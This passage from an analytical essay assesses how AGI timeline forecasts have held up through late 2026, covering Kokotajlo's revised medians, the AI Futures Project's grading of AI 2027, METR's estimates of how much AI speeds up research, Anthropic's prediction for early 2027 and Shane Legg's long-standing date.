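Defenders of the early forecasters can reply that good forecasting depends on understanding the subject, not on a general talent. Someone who knows why AI improves and what limits it should be better at predicting both next year's models and when AGI will arrive. Someone with excellent general habits but no such understanding may be bad at both. On this view, the early forecasters' success is evidence that they have a sound causal model of AI progress, and the weak results for generalists and futurists aren't relevant to them.

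The nuclear forecasts support this reply. In 1997, one expert reasoned that many countries could build a bomb but powerful forces deterred most of them. The expert predicted that India and Pakistan would soon declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues think that a few questions may have been enough to reach such forecasts: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels threatened, and whether reassurance or pressure could make it stop. The same questions work for forecasts 5 and 25 years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the border experts did no better than generalists because nobody understands the causes of border changes as well as the engineering of a bomb.

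Luu also found that forecasters with deep knowledge of a subject tended to be more accurate. He praised Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, who foresaw that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system. But he picked his successful forecasters from memory because he already thought they had done well. He also gives the counterexample of Steve Ballmer, who later ran Microsoft. Ballmer had information as good as his predecessors' but said the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market.

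The reply is a good one, but how much it helps the early forecasters depends on what their models contain. The scaling law that Amodei helped to publish predicts a language model's loss, but not what loss AGI requires. Kokotajlo's 2021 model was mostly that developers would keep scaling, take the obvious next step and sell the result. That model worked well and should still help him predict what AI companies will do next. But his AGI dates depend on how much AI will speed up AI research, and the published part of the 2021 story didn't test his understanding of that, because it hardly mentions programming.

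An example from Tetlock and colleagues shows how a good near-term forecast can come with a bad model of what follows. Suppose in 1997 one forecaster gave North Korea's government a 20 per cent chance of surviving the next ten years, and a 90 per cent chance of getting the bomb if it did. Another gave it a 90 per cent chance of surviving and a 20 per cent chance of getting the bomb if it did. Both forecasts imply an 18 per cent chance of a nuclear North Korea. The government survived and got the bomb. The second forecaster was right about the earlier question, survival, but the first better understood what a surviving North Korea would do. Similarly, someone could correctly predict when AI will automate coding and be wrong about how much that will speed up research.

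## How have the early forecasters' AGI timelines held up so far?

AGI had not arrived by the start of December 2026, and the dates that Kokotajlo and most of the other early forecasters favour are still in the future, so nobody can judge them yet. But Kokotajlo has revised his date several times and usually explained why, his group has compared events with *AI 2027*, and some of the shorter-term forecasts behind the AGI dates can now be checked.

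### Kokotajlo's medians

The AI Futures Project has published a record of Kokotajlo's medians from 2018 to January 2026. The last three rows below come from its later updates and from a November 2026 podcast.

| Date of forecast | Median for AGI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | Inferred from a 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | Inferred from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Stated, for a "point of no return" |
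| August 2021 | 2029 | Stated |
| December 2022 | 2027 | From the group's record |
| February 2025 | 2028 | Stated |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | Stated |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Stated |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | Stated as about 1.5 years sooner |
| August 2026 | about the start of 2029 | Inferred; slightly sooner again |
| November 2026 | late 2027 or 2028 | Inferred from several probabilities |

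The two oldest figures are guesses. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2040 on the forecasting website Metaculus, and Lifland later suggested that this might mean a median of about 2070. But a 30 per cent chance by 2040 is also consistent with a median of 2055 or 2100.

By far the largest well-dated move was Kokotajlo's, from about 2050 to 2030, within 2020. The release of GPT-3 that May is the obvious explanation, but the record contains no stated reason. Part of the change may be because his November 2020 forecast was for the point after which people can no longer change how things turn out, which could come before or after AGI.

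The AI Futures Project's dates in the latest rows are not strictly comparable with its older ones, because they leave out the possibility of governments slowing AI down. In August 2026 the project admitted that it had never been clear whether the older dates allowed for such slowdowns, and that some members had assumed they did not.

### Why the date moved

Kokotajlo's median fell from 2029 to 2027 around the time he joined OpenAI and stayed there for about two years. It moved to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, another forecaster. They estimated when AI would max out a benchmark of research tasks, then added time for the gaps between doing well on a benchmark and doing the real job. Kokotajlo suspected he found this convincing because progress from making models bigger had already seemed to slow.

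Six months later he moved his forecast to the end of 2029, after talking to Ryan Greenblatt and broadly agreeing with him. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) explained that there had been good arguments for expecting very fast progress that year, enough that AI might already have been completing eight-hour software tasks half the time. Instead, progress was only somewhat faster than before. The length of task that AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run, and much larger training runs had produced no big jump.

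The next delay came with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI Futures Project's new model of AI progress, which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A significant reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated.

Kokotajlo then brought his median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). New models had kept up the fast trend in METR's time horizon, and he cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also shortened the task that an AI must handle with 80 per cent reliability to count as an Automated Coder, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

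This is a legitimate reason to change a forecast, but it is a judgement about how long a task an Automated Coder must be able to complete. No trend determines that length, and the estimate changed by a factor of three in response to a single impressive model.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that by August Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027. He gave it a 10 per cent chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 90 per cent chance by April 2030. Lifland's median was January 2030, and his 90 per cent date was October 2070. The two men work together and use the same model. Replying to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland guessed that their biggest difference outside the model was "vibes". He said that progress in coding agents felt to Kokotajlo as if it led to an Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028, while to Lifland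 it felt slower.

### What the newspapers reported

Most of these forecast changes got little attention outside the field. The exception was the shift to later dates around the turn of 2026, when the Guardian, the Independent and others mixed up the old most likely year with newer medians. Some of them also credited Kokotajlo with the default forecast on the group's website, which used Lifland's assumptions. The group accepted part of the blame for not reporting its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

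The choice of 2027 made the mistake easy to make. Lifland said on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing.

The headlines were right about the direction, though. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030 in nine months. In December 2022 he expected AGI in about four and a half years, and in January 2026, three years later, he expected it in almost five. By November 2026 the news had reversed, and Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported on experts who thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

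### Good updating, or a date nobody knew?

Kokotajlo moved his forecast date for AGI from 2027 to 2030 and most of the way back in under two years. An admirer can credit him with publicly changing his mind in both directions when the evidence changed, while a critic can argue that a date that moved so much was never worth much.

If forecasters weigh evidence properly, the squares of their revisions should on average add up to no more than the variance of their initial distribution. This gives a rough check on whether they have changed their minds too much. Kokotajlo's revisions from December 2022 to November 2026 were roughly +1, +1.5, +1, −1.5, −0.5 and −1 years. The squares add up to a little under 8, a variance that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.8 years. Anyone who initially gives a 10 per cent chance that AGI will come at least 15 years after their median has a larger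 variance than that. The rule strictly applies to means rather than medians, but the difference in variance is large enough to allow for this.

So his revisions are about what we should expect from a careful person who is unsure of the date by several years. This supports the admirer's view that he handled the evidence reasonably, and the critic's view that he did not know the date to within a year or two, which he had said himself. A reader who adopted his estimate of 2029 in August 2021 and ignored everything since would have stayed within about two years of every median he later gave, so following each revision would have gained that reader very little.

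Lifland's forecast has changed more than Kokotajlo's. In 2021 his median for transformative AI was about 2060, and he deliberately discounted the views of people in AI safety because he thought the field attracted those with short timelines. His median moved to 2050 in 2022, to 2038 and then 2035 in 2024, to 2032 at the end of that year, and to 2031 in April 2025, before moving back to 2035. The gap between his forecast and Kokotajlo's shrank from about 31 years in 2021 to four years by January 2026, and nearly all of that change came from Lifland.

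Lifland's convergence on Kokotajlo's timeline counts in Kokotajlo's favour, but less than it seems to. When Lifland revised his forecast in 2022, he said he had underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. But he attributes his 2024 revision, to 2035, at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. To that extent he was deferring to others, and his convergence can't confirm that Kokotajlo was right.

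### Grading *AI 2027*

The group also checks its dates by comparing the pace of events with the pace in *AI 2027*. It estimates a pace for each numerical prediction, then averages the results. For example, if the scenario had a benchmark score rising from 40 to 80 over a year and the score actually rose to 70, progress would, on a simple count, be at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace.

In February 2026, using data up to the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project arrived at about 65 per cent. By July it preferred 75 per cent, and in August it gave a range of roughly 70 to 90 per cent. To turn a pace into a date, divide the time an event takes in the scenario by the pace:

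arrival = April 2025 + (months after April 2025 in the scenario ÷ pace)

In the scenario, AI takes over coding after about 21 months, and superintelligence arrives after about 33, by the end of 2027. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, these would take 32 and 51 months, putting them in December 2027 and mid-2029. At 75 per cent, AI would take over coding in the summer of 2027. The group expected the actual dates to be somewhat later because growth in computing power and the research workforce would slow.

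Few forecasters do anything like this, and it is far more useful than pointing to the predictions that came true. The percentage still needs careful handling, because the AI Futures Project wrote the scenario, chose the measures, made the estimates and averaged them. It published its spreadsheet, but many of the qualitative verdicts depended on vague wording. A reader of the project's blog asked how it could grade its statement that rivals were three to nine months behind the leading company without naming that company, and pointed out that it had never defined "frequently" updated models. The same reader had understood from the scenario that the leading company would keep a much better model private for months, whereas the public now seemed to be getting the best coding agents only about a month late. One of the graders agreed with this last point and said he had forgotten to mention it.

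Two outsiders gave similar estimates. One, a reader who had reviewed the scenario the previous November, said that, if pressed, he would have put the pace at 75 to 80 per cent. The other posted an estimate of 70 per cent from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Both had seen the group's figure first, so their estimates are mild support at best.

The choice of average matters more than the verdict on any single prediction. In February the group averaged by category and got between 58 and 66 per cent. When it averaged the individual predictions instead, the mean was 75 per cent and the median 84. The group had a reason for preferring categories, but by the formula above, 58 per cent puts coding automation in April 2028 and 84 per cent puts it in May 2027.

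Some of the measures also changed between the gradings. By August the group had dropped its predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power because they were old. Its largest error was on public awareness of AI, where the survey it used showed no change, and it had begun to wonder whether it had picked a bad measure. Public awareness probably doesn't belong in a measure of how fast AI is improving. But forecasters are much more likely to question a measure when it shows they were wrong, and removing this one would raise the measured pace.

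The hardest quantity to grade is how much AI speeds up coding. *AI 2027* came out before METR published a study in which developers worked more slowly with AI. After the study, the *AI 2027* forecasters decided that their starting estimate had been too high, and that AI sped up coding at the end of 2025 about as much as they had originally assumed for the beginning of the year.

By the summer of 2026 the evidence still conflicted. A newer METR study found that developers were only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, though METR thought this was too low because people who liked AI were reluctant to take part. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speedup. Kokotajlo settled on a twofold speedup, which puts the Automated Coder about 21 months away on the simple version of his method. If everything else stayed the same, a speedup of 1.2 would put it 33 months away, and a speedup of 4 would put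 it 13 months away.

The clearest miss was about China. *AI 2027* has the Chinese Communist Party merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and making a huge effort to get computing power. The group conceded that this did not seem to have happened. The scenario was roughly right that Chinese models would be about six months behind, as one index put the gap at seven. The group also thought that the leading American companies had not reached the level of security the scenario gave them. The "75 per cent of the pace" figure covers only predictions with numbers, so these misses don't lower it, and a reader could easily take it for a score on the whole scenario.

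### The November revision

The August grading went out of date within three months. At the start of November, METR published its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues used these figures to derive their factor of 1.7, which put events five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August a related measure, the speedup in software research, had been among the furthest behind.

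In 2025 the group moved its dates later, largely because it came to expect smaller speedups before full automation. On METR's estimate, the original scenario was closer to the truth than the more careful model that replaced it. That makes Kokotajlo's 2027 forecast look better, but it makes his later revisions, which had seemed to show good judgement, look worse.

The group quickly produced several new dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher, its milestone for automated AI research.

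| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Keep only the model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The February date deserves the least trust. Fewer than one in 25 of the runs with Kokotajlo's assumptions had reached a speedup of 1.7 by November. Keeping only those runs means relying on the most extreme results of a model that has just failed, and the group could not firmly establish why it failed. When the group also required the runs to match a speedup of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates were later.

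The other methods don't share this fault, but the whole revision depends heavily on METR's report. METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If it were 1.3, the speedup from AI would be far below 1.7, even if AI had caused all of the acceleration. Few outsiders can check which figure is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

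Outside reactions varied widely. Mowshowitz thought the move towards shorter timelines was right, but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He worried that some people were overreacting, and thought many of them were only now making changes they should have made months earlier.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that people are reading too much into METR's findings on how far AI was automating AI research, which Tadepalli had at first largely endorsed. People with long timelines mostly doubt a later step, from an excellent automated researcher to AI that beats top experts at everything, because that step may need data from fields where data is slow to collect. METR's report has no evidence on that step. Tadepalli also suspected that extra computing power for experiments explained some of the acceleration. His main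 point seems correct, and it is a reason to move the date for automated research much more than the date for AGI.

Later that month Kokotajlo discussed the same question with Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) found that they agreed on more than he had expected. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50 per cent, and Erdil at around 20. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. In 2023 he had said that AI was about 40 years from being able to do nearly all remote jobs. The milestones differ, but Erdil's forecast has clearly become much earlier, while Kokotajlo's is back near the date he gave in 2023.

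### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

Anthropic, Amodei's company, made a bolder forecast than Kokotajlo did. In an October 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. In March 2025 Anthropic went further and told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined powerful AI as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone on long tasks, which is close to AGI as defined here.

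Greenblatt later put the chance of this happening on time at about 6 per cent. The trend he had described in August 2025, in which the length of task that AI could complete doubled every 135 days, helps to explain why. At that rate, the length would grow about 16-fold by early 2027, from a little over two hours to roughly a working week. That would be impressive, but well short of a Nobel Prize winner's research programme. The length has since grown faster than this, which weakens part of his case.

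Anthropic gave no probability, but "expect" implies more than 50 per cent. Suppose it meant 60 per cent. If powerful AI doesn't arrive on time, the result will favour Greenblatt, who gave it a 6 per cent chance, by a little over two to one (0.94 ÷ 0.4). If it does, the result will favour Anthropic by ten to one (0.6 ÷ 0.06), a larger ratio because Greenblatt was more confident.

He will probably win. Even the AI Futures Project, after its November revision, gave only a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything by the end of 2027, and Anthropic's forecast period ends many months earlier. But if the forecast missed by a year, it would still be much better than most people thought when Anthropic made it. Todd found that other forecasts by the leaders of AI companies were also slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months tended to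 take between six and 18. If the same ratio held for Anthropic's forecast, the AI it describes would arrive between early 2027 and early 2031, although Todd drew the ratio from much shorter forecasts.

Anthropic's current position is narrower. In the document it filed before selling shares to the public, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration (quoted in Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The threshold requires AI progress at twice the fastest rate that Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, thinks the company has already crossed it.

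Twice the old rate of progress falls short of a datacentre full of Nobel Prize winners. We would expect to see it shortly before one if research automation leads quickly to AGI, but also if automation speeds things up for a while and then runs into limits. The company has a financial interest in sounding close to a breakthrough, but it also faces legal penalties for misleading investors, so the statement is probably more careful than its public forecasts.

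### Shane Legg's date

Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder, is one of the few people who named a date early and kept it. In a blog post at the end of 2011, he repeated his forecast from earlier years that human-level AI would most likely arrive in 2025, with a mean of 2028. In 2023 he still gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028. AGI here means matching top experts, which is a higher bar than human-level AI, so his date for it would be later.

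His most likely year has now passed, but that is weak evidence against him. His distribution was lopsided, and those figures imply slightly less than a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by the end of 2026. In the 2011 post, he also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a forecast that anyone can now check. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and could solve simple new problems.

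No system like the one Legg forecast in 2011 existed by the end of 2019, when the leading language model, GPT-2, handled only text. DeepMind's Gato, which could chat, describe pictures and control a robot arm, came out in 2022, and chatbots that could process images and speech followed. Legg was about three years too early on an eight-year forecast, which is good for 2011, when few researchers would have predicted this. If his 2028 date for human-level AI is too early by the same proportion, the 17 years from 2011 become about 23, and the date moves to about 2034.

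Legg has kept his date for more than a decade in a job that requires him to follow AI progress, which suggests that events have gone as he expected. But he has said that he formed his view after reading Ray Kurzweil, who argued in 1999 that computing power would keep growing exponentially and expected human-level AI by 2029. Their forecasts are therefore closer to one early forecast than to two. Kurzweil's other predictions did badly, so if AGI does arrive around 2029, readers who judged him by his general record will have ignored one of the most accurate long-range forecasts of it.

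We also remember Legg partly because his date is still possible. Yudkowsky's early dates of 2008 and 2010 passed without AGI, and nobody now cites them as a reason to trust him.

### The next dates to come due

In February 2024 Kokotajlo wrote that there was about a 50 per cent chance of AGI within three years. That period ends in February 2027, at about the same time as Anthropic's. AGI probably won't arrive by then, but the outcome of a single 50 per cent forecast is weak evidence of how good a forecaster is.

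We should learn more from Kokotajlo's disagreement with Erdil, because they gave different probabilities for the same event. If AI surpasses every human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029, the result will favour Kokotajlo by at least 2.5 to 1. If it doesn't, the result will favour Erdil by at least 1.6 to 1, unless governments or companies have deliberately slowed AI down. In that case, both could reasonably say their forecasts weren't tested.
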